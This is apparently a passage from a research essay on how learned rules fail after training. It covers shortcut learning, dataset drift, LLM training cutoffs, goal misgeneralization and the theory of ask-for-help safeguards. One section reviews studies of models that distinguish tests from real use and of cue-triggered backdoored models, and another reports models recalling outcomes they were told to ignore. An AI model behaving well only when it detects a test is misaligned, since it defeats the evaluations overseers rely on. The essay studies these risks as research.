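In a 2020 experiment, Harshay Shah and colleagues joined a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks classified new pairs almost perfectly, even when the researchers shuffled the photographs. When they shuffled the digits instead, accuracy fell to about chance, which showed that the networks had learned the digits and ignored the vehicles.

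A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner gives each picture the score

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and chooses the class from the score's sign. Colour, x₁, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Shape, x₂, is +0.1 and −0.1, because the learner detects it only weakly. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. If both weights start at zero, w₂ always remains a tenth of w₁, so shape contributes only a hundredth as much to the score as colour does. When the two conflict, colour decides. Longer training does not help, because colour is never wrong in the training pictures.

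If colour were wrong in 2% of those pictures, the errors on them would keep changing the weights until the learner relied on shape. Similarly, in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, described in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, a program was trained on a video game to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right rather than to seek the coin, and moving the coin in about 2% of training levels was enough to fix this. This wasn't obvious in advance, since many strange rules also fit the altered levels. But the designers could supply exceptions only because they knew what to vary, and no one can collect exceptions from after T.

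*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) suggests distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. If a very small network can solve a task that has puzzled engineers for decades, it has probably found a superficial clue that will fail elsewhere, even if it works on held-out data. The paper uses small networks to detect such clues. This test helps only when the clue is easier to learn than the real task. For a pump that has always started, the rule that it will keep starting is already about as easy to learn as a rule can be.

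### What a network does with the date

When the date is one of the inputs, the network's design can determine its forecasts after T. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A small network of m such units that takes only the time t as input computes

f(t) = c + a₁ max(0, w₁t + b₁) + … + aₘ max(0, wₘt + bₘ)

where training sets the values of a, b, c and w. Each unit is zero on one side of the point t = −b/w and follows a straight line on the other side. The sum therefore consists of straight pieces that meet at no more than m points. After the last of these points, every unit with a positive w stays on and every unit with a negative w stays off. Adding up the units that stay on gives

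f(t) = (c + sum of ab) + (sum of aw) × t

This is a straight line that continues forever, whatever shape the network learned before it.

For example, suppose the true value alternates between 0 and 1, and the training data cover t = 0 to t = 4. The network

f(t) = max(0, t) − 2 max(0, t − 1) + 2 max(0, t − 2) − 2 max(0, t − 3)

gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 at these times, so it fits perfectly. But its last bend is at t = 3, and from there it follows a line with a slope of −1. At t = 5 it gives −1 when the true value is 1, and at t = 10 it gives −6 when the true value is 0.

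Even a constant pattern may not continue. To forecast whether the pump will start, a network usually converts its score f into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Suppose its score over the first 1,000 mornings is

f(t) = 10 − 0.002t

The predicted probability of a start is then above 99.9% on every morning in the record, but it falls to 50% by morning 5,000 and to less than 1 in 20,000 by morning 10,000. The network is a threshold predictor, although nobody specified a T. A negative slope like this can be left over from the random starting parameters, because once the forecasts are nearly perfect, the remaining errors are too small to correct it quickly. If the slope were positive, the predicted probability of a start would keep rising towards 100%.

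Deeper networks of these units also consist of finitely many straight pieces, so they too follow a straight line far enough out in any direction. Units that level off for large inputs lead to a constant forecast, while units based on sine waves can keep oscillating. If designers give each year its own input, which is 1 in that year and 0 otherwise, next year's input is always 0 during training, so ordinary gradient descent leaves the parameters attached to it at their random starting values. If designers leave out the date, the forecast cannot depend on it, as long as no other input reveals it. The network will then follow the continuing rule even if the pump does not.

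### Whether large models approximate Solomonoff induction

Large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text, have revived interest in Solomonoff's theory. Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that training such a model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that its predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues think there is preliminary evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate their version of the theory, and note that leading designs are getting closer to being able to carry out any computation.

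*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its title contrasts compressing data by exploiting how often things occur, as in Claude Shannon's information theory, with finding a program that generates the data. For example, the digits of π look random to a method that uses only frequencies, but a short program can produce them all.

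In an older experiment, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) tested whether models keep following a rule in unfamiliar circumstances. It used artificial languages whose strings combine rules, such as having equal numbers of a's and b's and putting every a before every b. Trained models were given the beginning of a string that broke one rule, and the test was whether they still followed the other. The paper used Solomonoff's prior to work out what an ideal predictor would do. It also compared several network designs and found that whether a model kept following the rule depended partly on its design. Transformers, the design behind most language models, did well on most of the languages but struggled with the simplest type.

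Sterkenburg argued that any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of computer, so we also need to say how closely a model approximates it and on what data. A network trained to minimise log loss moves towards the probabilities of whatever source produced its training sequences. If randomly chosen programs produced them, as in work by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues in 2024, the ideal result is a time-limited version of Solomonoff's predictor. A network trained on human writing would ideally become a good predictor of human writing, so its expectation that a long run will break depends on how often similar runs break in text and on what people have written about pumps.

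A low average loss, like the limit on total error, does not rule out late failure. A single error of 17 bits over a trillion pieces of text raises the average by less than 2 × 10^(−11) bits, which is far too little for any benchmark to detect. An error after the test ends does not affect the result.

A network that very closely approximated the ideal predictor would also favour the rule that continues, but this would not rule out a late switch. The ideal predictor gives substantial weight to some simple rules that later fail, and the network might do the same. Christiano's argument about simulated universes is harder to apply to networks. Carlsmith calls its relevance to present-day networks extremely unclear, and Belrose and Pope reject the comparison because networks look nothing like a predictor with unlimited computing power.

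## How trained systems have fared beyond their training data

A trained system may fail because the world changed or because it had learned a wrong rule, and we cannot tell which from the log of errors alone. We also need to know whether some other rule, using the same inputs, would have worked both before and after the failure. If so, the system had learned the wrong rule. If not, the world changed, at least as far as we can tell from those inputs.

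### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's Google searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures usually arrive about two weeks late. Google wanted Flu Trends to predict them sooner. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those whose popularity best matched 1,152 past data points from the CDC, and chose 45.

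With 50 million candidate search terms, some will match the flu figures by coincidence. If an unrelated term had a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching well, for example, about 500 would do so. Searches about high school basketball followed the flu figures closely because both have a winter season. The engineers removed terms like these by hand, but could only remove the ones that looked odd.

Flu Trends first failed in 2009, when it completely missed the H1N1 flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season. The tool had partly learned to detect winter. Flu and winter had occurred together throughout the training data, so those data gave little reason to prefer a flu detector to a winter detector. A rule based only on searches by people who were ill would presumably have worked both before and during the pandemic, so the rule Flu Trends had learned seems to have been wrong from the start.

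Google revised Flu Trends in 2009 and then changed it little until October 2013. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and reached more than double the CDC's figures the following season. It overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

Alarming news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu in the second of those seasons, but it cannot explain two years of overestimates. Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause. Google announced in June 2011 that its results would suggest further searches, and in February 2012 that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" would return possible diagnoses. Both changes could increase flu searches without an increase in flu. If this explanation is right, the world had changed, because the same number of searches now corresponded to less illness than before.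 Outsiders could not confirm this directly, since Google never published its 45 search terms.

Comparing Flu Trends with a forecast based on the CDC's own slightly outdated figures would have exposed the problem. That forecast had an average error 36% lower than that of Flu Trends, and combining the two sources cut the error by more than half. One week's error also helped to predict the next, so anyone who checked the estimates against the CDC's figures as they arrived could have corrected much of the bias.

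### Training on earlier years and testing on later ones

Researchers can measure this kind of decay by training a system on data up to some year and testing it on later years. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) did this with three collections. One contains 37,921 portraits of American high school students from 1905 to 2013, each labelled male or female. Another contains summaries of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025, which the system must sort by subject.

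| Task and system | Score in the training period | Score on later years |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits, best image networks | about 93% | about 79% |
| Portraits, small general-purpose network | about 69% | about 62% |
| Scientific papers, most systems | 97% to 98% | about 3 points lower |

The portrait scores are percentages of correct answers. The score for papers is the AUC, the chance that a system rates a random paper on a subject above a random paper that is not on it. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

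On the portraits, the networks that scored best in their own period declined the most outside it. These networks detect small local patterns, and they came to rely heavily on details around the eyes. Holzinger and Colletti think these details were the most specific to their period, so they became less useful as hairstyles, clothing and image quality changed. For the years furthest from training, every network performed close to chance. This fits the theorem, whose guarantee for a learned rule holds only if the features the rule uses keep the same joint probabilities. However, the networks also differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

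There was a similar trade-off in the third collection, of Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict a review's star rating from its text. Networks that processed the words in order fitted the training period best, but their error rose by up to 0.128 on later reviews, to about 0.82. The error of a network that ignored word order started higher but rose by less than 0.09. On the scientific papers, all the trained networks started from the same pretrained language model, which had already captured most of what the task required, and their performance fell by similar small amounts.

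It is hard to tell whether the networks failed on the portraits because the world changed or because they had learned the wrong rule. People can presumably recognise most of the students from any decade, so some rule works throughout, and the networks had not found it. But a network that relied on hairstyles was using a pattern that did hold when its training portraits were taken.

Part of a drop in score may also come from harder data. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks that compare a system's score in its own period with its average score in later periods. Suppose a system scores 90% in its own period and 75% ten years later. If a new system trained on the later data scores 80% there, 10 of the 15 lost points come from harder data and the other 5 from the age of the rule. The paper attributes much of the lasting gap in earlier work to slow adaptation rather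 than a complete failure to generalise.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, removed this effect with a measure called excess loss:

excess loss = loss on year t after training on year s − loss on year t after training on year t

One study trained a separate language model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of three large collections of web text, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. The excess loss on text from another year was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap between them. It was also larger when a model was tested on text from after its training year, as happens when a model is put to use, than on text from before it. A likely reason is that later text often discusses earlier events, while earlier text cannot discuss later ones.

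Thomas and colleagues also tested how well a model's past scores predict its future ones, using 19 openly available models and 12 sets of dated questions. Older scores gave less accurate forecasts, and the largest errors grew fastest. Using only the latest year's score, instead of the average over all earlier years, reduced the forecast error by about a third. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, a twelve-month-old score gave more than twice the error of a score from the previous month.

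Later data were not always harder. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were worse at predicting scientific citations for more recent papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news.

The forecast error rose smoothly with the age of the score, with no age at which old scores suddenly became useless. This does not show that the scores themselves changed smoothly. Suppose a model scores 90% on questions from every year up to 2017 and 80% on questions from every year after that. We forecast each year from 2018 to 2025 using the score from one, four or eight years before:

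| Age of the score used | Forecasts that are 10 points too high | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 of 8 | 1.25 points |
| 4 years | 4 of 8 | 5 points |
| 8 years | 8 of 8 | 10 points |

The average error rises in a straight line even though the only change was sudden. Averages over many starting years can therefore hide a threshold, although they do show how much a rule's performance typically changes.

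### A jump at the training cutoff

For language models, the time threshold is the training cutoff, after which their training data contain little or no text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test models trained on historical text. Log loss began to rise around each model's cutoff and was higher overall for later events. The rise was not perfectly sharp, perhaps because people had written little about the most recent events by the time the training data ended.

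*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found a much sharper change in models that forecast world events. For events before the cutoff, the researchers asked the models to forecast as if they did not know the outcome. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

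| | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Models, on average | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| People on the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.232 | 0.243 |

GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its training cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. Because the jumps came at different dates, a single sudden change in the world cannot explain both. People also found the questions from before and after the cutoffs about equally hard. The models had been recalling the outcomes of the earlier questions, even when instructed not to. Someone who judged them on those questions would have thought they made half as much error as people, but on later questions they did only about as well as people.

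Testing only on events after the cutoff would have revealed this, but the tester has to know the cutoff date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's training data may extend up to a few months past the date its developer gives. A model may also have more than one cutoff. Anthropic gave January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4 and the model itself answered April 2024, while *LLMLagBench* (2025) detected partial cutoffs in February 2023 and December 2024. A test on supposedly new events may therefore include some from before the real cutoff.

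### Equal scores and different rules

The best-known evidence that training can leave open which rule a model learns comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), in which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same pictures. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training, such as the starting parameters.

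| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies had nearly the same scores on ordinary pictures, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on altered ones. On pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings, the copies had similar average scores, but any two of them gave different answers for about half of the pictures, compared with about a quarter for ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

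D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many predictors that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Underspecification differs from a flaw that the training data produce in every predictor. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in training, so any learner optimizing for accuracy would have used them. If predictors trained by the same procedure fail in different ways, however, the training data did not determine the rule.

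In a more practical example, the researchers trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease from medical images, again varying only the random starting parameters of the final stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies had predicted probabilities that were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but differed noticeably in reliability on the fifth. A hospital that bought a new type of camera could therefore get a better or worse system depending on those random starting parameters.

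Their example of a simulated epidemic shows how large the disagreement can become even when the world follows one fixed rule. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the average number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. Suppose one forecaster uses β = 0.2 and D = 10, and another uses β = 1.1 and D = 1. Both get a growth rate of 0.1, or about 10.5% more infections each day. But the largest share of the population infected at once is

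1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD

The first forecaster's reproduction number, R, is 2, which gives a predicted peak of about 15% of the population, or about 153,000 people in a city of one million. The second forecaster's R is 1.1, which gives a peak of about 0.4%, or about 4,300 people. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the peak depended on the fitting procedure's starting value for D, the length of time patients stay infectious. More early case counts would do little to show which forecast is right, but doctors could find out by measuring D in patients.

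Better models still had this problem in 2020. A larger classifier, pretrained on far more pictures, averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 46.2% on pictures with altered contrast. The standard deviation across its copies was 1.9 points on the altered pictures, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary ones. A related problem appeared in the later work on portraits, where network designs that scored higher in the training period often lost more afterwards.

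### The coin at the end of the level

Later researchers have also refined the coin-seeking experiment. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test whether a game-playing program, or agent, could cope with levels it had not seen. The agent starts at the left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can test an agent on as many new ones as they like. But the coin is always at the far right, so researchers cannot tell from this test whether an agent is looking for the coin or running to the end.

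In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which it learned to go right instead of seeking a coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent could still get past the obstacles, unlike an agent that dies or gets stuck in an unfamiliar level. Seeking the coin would have worked in both versions of the game, so the agent had learned the wrong rule.

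Moving the coin in a few training levels corrects the mistake, and so does moving it a short way in every level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of each level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

A year later, another experiment showed that a score alone can mislead and that what an agent does after failing can be more informative. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected a moved coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and often ran straight past it. It probably collected many coins because they lay on its route, and its small advantage over the baseline may have come from avoiding obstacles.

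### Thresholds between testing and use

As with the yellow pixel, the threshold in several of these examples was a feature other than the date: the position of a coin, the type of camera or the season in which flu arrived. Any feature can be a threshold if it has one value in all the cases where people check a predictor and another in the cases where they rely on it.

The most troublesome feature for a predictor to depend on is whether a case is a test. If a predictor behaves well in every test and differently in real use, no number of tests will reveal the difference. A predictor that changes on a certain date will at least err once that date has passed, but someone who only runs tests never crosses the threshold into real use. The rule of three would still give a correct upper limit on the error rate in tests, but not in real use.

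Recent language models have some of the abilities that a predictor would need to fail only after a certain time. In *TiEBe* (2025), most models refused to answer questions about events after their training data much more often than questions about earlier events, so they can distinguish the two to some extent. Researchers have also trained models to change their behaviour when a particular cue appears, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tests a way of detecting such models.

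*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to classify each one. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. Part of the signal may be accidental, since scores also depended on which model had produced the record.

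This experiment measured an ability, not how often a model considers the question without a prompt. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of pre-release runs Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. A model may consider this and still behave exactly as it would in real use, so the figure is not a rate of bad behaviour. But it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about real use than it would be if the model could not tell the two apart.

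### How often failure is sudden

In the cases above, performance declined gradually when many small things changed together, such as vocabulary or the look of photographs, and dropped suddenly when a single feature that had hardly varied in training took a new value. How quickly a rule fails therefore depends on how quickly the features it uses change, and a rule that was wrong all along may fail gradually or suddenly.

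We cannot estimate from these cases what share of all failures are sudden. Researchers choose which systems to test, and a striking failure is more likely to attract attention than a system that keeps working. In the other direction, a system whose threshold lies in the future still counts as a success. Even the benchmarks that sample many years mostly report averages, which can make a single jump look like a gradual decline.

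Testing on held-out data from the training period would have missed nearly all of these failures. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones catches gradual decay, but it would probably have missed the flu tool's failure in 2009, because a winter detector would also have done well on one more ordinary winter. To catch that failure in advance, someone would have had to suspect that the tool depended on the season and find data on flu at another time of year. Testing with the coin moved or the camera changed takes the same foresight. Comparing predictions with outcomes in real use does not require guessing the threshold, but it reveals a failure only after the first errors, and only where someone eventually learns the right answer.

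## How to act when late failure cannot be ruled out

If a gardener's pump fails one morning, the gardener can water the plants by hand and stop trusting the forecast that the pump would keep working. A mine owner who relies on such a forecast may learn that it was wrong only after the crew has drowned, so the owner has to decide beforehand how seriously to take threshold predictors that no record can refute.

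Some people think a possibility deserves no attention if there is no evidence for it, because anyone can invent endless possibilities of this kind, and a person who heeded them all could never act. Others think that if a failure would do enough harm, precautions against it can be justified even when nothing in the record suggests it will happen.

### One probability, two losses

Suppose both owners accept the earlier estimate of about a 1 in 130,000 chance of a switch after morning 1,500, and either can hire a standby pump for $100 a day.

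| | Garden | Mine |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the pump fails without a standby | $200 | $200 million |
| Expected loss on morning 1,501 | 0.15 cents | about $1,540 |
| Cost of the standby pump | $100 | $100 |

The standby pump is worth buying for the mine but not for the garden. In general, a precaution that costs c and fully prevents a loss L is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above c/L. This threshold is 1 in 2 for the garden and 1 in 2 million for the mine.

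A sceptic can object that the probability came from the length of a program, not from observations of pumps. The record also fits a predictor on which switching on the standby pump on morning 1,501 floods the mine. If the two disasters are equally probable and would cost the same, the standby pump is worth nothing. Deciding by expected loss also gives too much influence to whoever claims the largest loss, since a claimed loss of 10^20 dollars would justify spending $100 at any probability above 1 in 10^18.

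These are good reasons to ignore invented disasters, but they are weaker in the case of the mine, because the owner knows that pumps wear out, that standby pumps rarely cause floods, and roughly what a flood would cost.

A learner can be cautious and still not know which action is safe, however. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, with nothing to distinguish them beforehand. Trying either one could leave the learner with low rewards forever, so it needs information from someone else.

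### Acting on agreement

The main formal proposal is to keep several of the most probable predictors, act where they agree and ask a trusted person where they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply it to a system that learns to copy a person, called the demonstrator. Each predictor is a rule for what the demonstrator would do, given everything that has happened so far. The system works as follows:

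1. It gives every predictor a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule each time the demonstrator acts.
2. It ranks the predictors by weight, and keeps one if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept predictor gives, and takes the action with that probability.
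4. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

For example, suppose one kept predictor gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 70% and 30%. The system takes the first action with probability 70%, takes the second with probability 10%, and asks with the remaining 20%.

Now suppose the demonstrator is the mine's engineer, who decides each morning whether to send the crew down or keep it at the surface. Three predictors have fitted every decision so far:

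| | Weight | Up to morning 1,500 | Mornings 1,501 to 1,600 | From morning 1,601 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing rule | 90% | send | send | send |
| Threshold predictor, T = 1,500 | 6% | send | keep up | keep up |
| Threshold predictor, T = 1,600 | 4% | send | send | keep up |

With α at 1%, the system keeps all three predictors. It sends the crew down without asking through morning 1,500. On morning 1,501, each action has zero probability under at least one of these predictors, so the system asks.

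If the engineer sends the crew down on morning 1,501, the predictor with T = 1,500 drops out, and the continuing rule's weight rises to about 96%. The system then acts alone for 99 mornings and asks once more on morning 1,601. If the engineer keeps the crew up on morning 1,501, the other two predictors drop out. A system that followed the majority of the weight would have sent the crew down that morning. This system would have done the same with α at 10%, because it would have kept only the continuing rule.

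This protects the crew from a bad predictor, but not from a pump that fails without warning. If the engineer cannot tell that the bearing has worn through, a perfect imitator of the engineer will miss it too.

### What the imitation theorem limits

Let w be the prior weight of the rule the demonstrator actually follows. Cohen and colleagues prove that the system keeps this rule in its set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, this probability is at least 99%. As long as the true rule stays in the set, the system never takes an action the demonstrator would never take, because the true rule gives that action probability zero, which makes the lowest probability in the set zero.

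They also limit the questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³

In the mine example, θ is always 0 or 1, so this limits the total number of questions. In general, it only forces questions to become rarer. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the cubes of θ would add up to about 2.6, but the system would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop asking.

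Since α must be smaller than w, the limit grows roughly as 1/w⁴. With two actions and the values above, it is about 5 × 10^19, which is far too large to be reassuring. In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, the system started with about half a million predictors and learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients. If the predictors began with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this case is about 2 × 10^50 questions, but the system asked only 487 on average over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

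Another theorem shows that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the true rule stays in the set. Cohen and colleagues argue that this matters for disasters because people keep the worst events extremely rare, so a rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%. But the theorem's upper limit on the event's probability under the imitator falls very slowly as its probability under the demonstrator falls. With the same two actions and weights, the limit is uninformative even for a single step unless the demonstrator's probability is below about 1 in 10^1,600,000. The limit is still useful for events whose probability under the demonstrator is exactly zero.

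### Rivals that depart one at a time

Threshold predictors are a particularly bad case for this method. Suppose a million rivals have the same weight as the true rule, and each departs from it on a different morning. Each question then eliminates only one rival, so the system needs a million questions. If each question eliminated half of the remaining rivals, 20 would be enough.

A commenter raised this problem under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021), an online post announcing the theorems. Cohen agreed that the number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w, but thought the case unrealistic because most wrong predictors would err early and in large groups. The commenter replied that wrong predictors that time their errors would not fail this way. If the true rule took 100 bits more to describe than such a predictor, there could be about 2^100 of them, and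 the system might have to ask 10^30 questions. Cohen expected the true rule to be simpler than these predictors.

Another commenter sketched a way to ask less often. Suppose we know that all dangerous predictors together have a prior weight of at most ε, and we discard any predictor with a weight below δ. If there are two possible actions and each predictor backs only one, the system can act whenever the surviving weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε, because the dangerous predictors cannot have changed which action has more weight. The number of questions is then roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, that is about 1,010 instead of a million. A single threshold predictor could no longer force a question, but the method requires knowing ε.

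### Heeding the most worried credible theory

Imitation requires a demonstrator who knows what to do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the method to theories about the world, including what the pump will do. Suppose one of the theories is right, but we don't know which. If we follow the majority, we may reject the right one. But if we use the highest probability of harm that any of the theories gives, we cannot underestimate that probability.

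To stop implausible theories from dominating, the method keeps only credible ones, using the same rule with α. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the kept theories. This holds for every action at every step, even if the world changes. A simpler version of the result assumes that every observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which excludes threshold predictors.

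Suppose the chance of a flood on morning 1,501 is 0.1% under the continuing theory and 100% under a threshold theory with 0.5% of the weight. The weighted average is about 0.6%, so an owner who accepts risks of up to 1% would send the crew down. With α at 0.1%, the kept theories include the threshold theory, so the estimate is 100% and the crew stays up.

The main drawback of a safeguard is excessive caution. In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a simulated player chose among ten levers for up to 25 turns, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With a small α, the safeguard blocked almost every choice, so the player rarely died but collected little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few choices and the player often died. At intermediate values, the safeguard did about as well as one that used the weighted average. A limit on the risk of each action can also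 be misleading, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

Blocking an action also prevents anyone from finding out whether it was safe. If the crew never goes down, a theory that sending them down causes a disaster from morning 1,501 onwards may never lose any weight. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. A mentor's successful trip would refute the theory, but whoever made the trip would be exposed to the possible disaster.

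### Asking about unfamiliar cases

A system can also ask a mentor for help when a case looks unfamiliar, without keeping a list of weighted theories. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) first shows that, in the worst case, any system that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor would certainly have avoided one.

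The proof divides the possible cases into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help identify the safe action in any other section. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. A system that has asked about few sections guesses wrong half the time, so its average risk is about 1 in 80,000 per step. After a million steps, its chance of having avoided a catastrophe is about e^(−12.5), or 1 in 270,000.

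The system can do much better if the mentor's rule comes from a family simple enough to learn, such as one with a finite VC dimension, and the cases are not too concentrated. The system uses an ordinary learning method to choose an action, but acts only if it finds a similar past case in which the mentor recommended that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The learning method limits the number of errors, and the similarity check limits the harm from each. Plaut and colleagues prove that as runs get longer, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the system asks approach zero.

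The 2025 paper extends the result to systems that also have to earn rewards while some errors are irreversible. Over N steps, the lost reward and the number of questions both grow roughly as

N^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a case. If we ignore the constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the method is not ready for practical use.

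Both papers assume that an action the mentor considers safe in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. In one of their examples, the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. A system that measures similarity by size alone will wrongly treat a 3.1 mm spot as familiar. It must recognise that this spot is different from one just under 3 mm, and that would take a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has.

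Dates raise the same difficulty. A system that treats neighbouring mornings as similar will not flag morning 1,501 as unusual, while one that treats every new date as unfamiliar will ask every day. Deciding when to ask therefore requires knowing which differences matter, and that is the original problem of induction.

### When the true rule is missing or help comes too late

The guarantees that use weighted predictors require the true rule to be on the original list and to stay in the set. But Cohen and colleagues admit that, in practice, no computer model matches a person exactly. They also have no general way to estimate w, which we need to choose α.

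A commenter on Cohen's post showed what can happen when α is too large. Suppose there are ten billion equally weighted predictors, and all but the true one recommend killing the demonstrator on the same day. With α at 1 in 10,000, the system keeps only 10,000 predictors and breaks ties arbitrarily, so the true predictor has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If it is left out, the kept predictors all agree, and the system kills the demonstrator without asking. With α below 1 in ten billion, the system keeps every predictor. The true one then disagrees with the rest, so the system asks before acting, and the answer eliminates every bad predictor at once.

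The person the system asks must also be available, know the answer and reply before the system has to act. An hour's wait for the engineer is acceptable at a mine, but not in a car about to hit something. Another commenter worried that many systems might stop to ask at the same moment. If 10,000 mines use the same predictors and share one engineer, that engineer may get 10,000 questions on morning 1,501.

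### Whether training resembles the Bayesian model

Participants in the same debate asked whether any of this applies to neural networks. The commenter who coined the term "inner alignment", for the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its trainers used, at first thought the proof avoided that problem by assuming the learner was a perfect Bayesian. The commenter withdrew the objection after others explained that Bayes' rule stood for the training process, but still doubted the comparison. A Bayesian tracks many hypotheses at once, while gradient descent searches locally and produces one network. If that network is a threshold predictor, there may be no record of alternatives to compare it with.

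A defender answered that any effective learning method must approximate Bayesian reasoning to some degree. We could also train several networks from different random starting points and ask for help when they disagree. In experiments on small networks by Mingard and colleagues, Bayes' rule predicted how complex the learned functions would be, which gives the defender some support. But that result is about the average outcome of training, and it doesn't give us a set of rival predictors that includes the true rule.

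Critics also argued that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same errors. Cohen agreed that this could happen and claimed to have solved the problem only for ideal Bayesian reasoners. The worry is realistic. When D'Amour and colleagues tested their image classifiers on familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies agreed on about half of the pictures, but each was right on only 26%. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least about a quarter. A system that asked for help only when the copies disagreed would have missed those errors.

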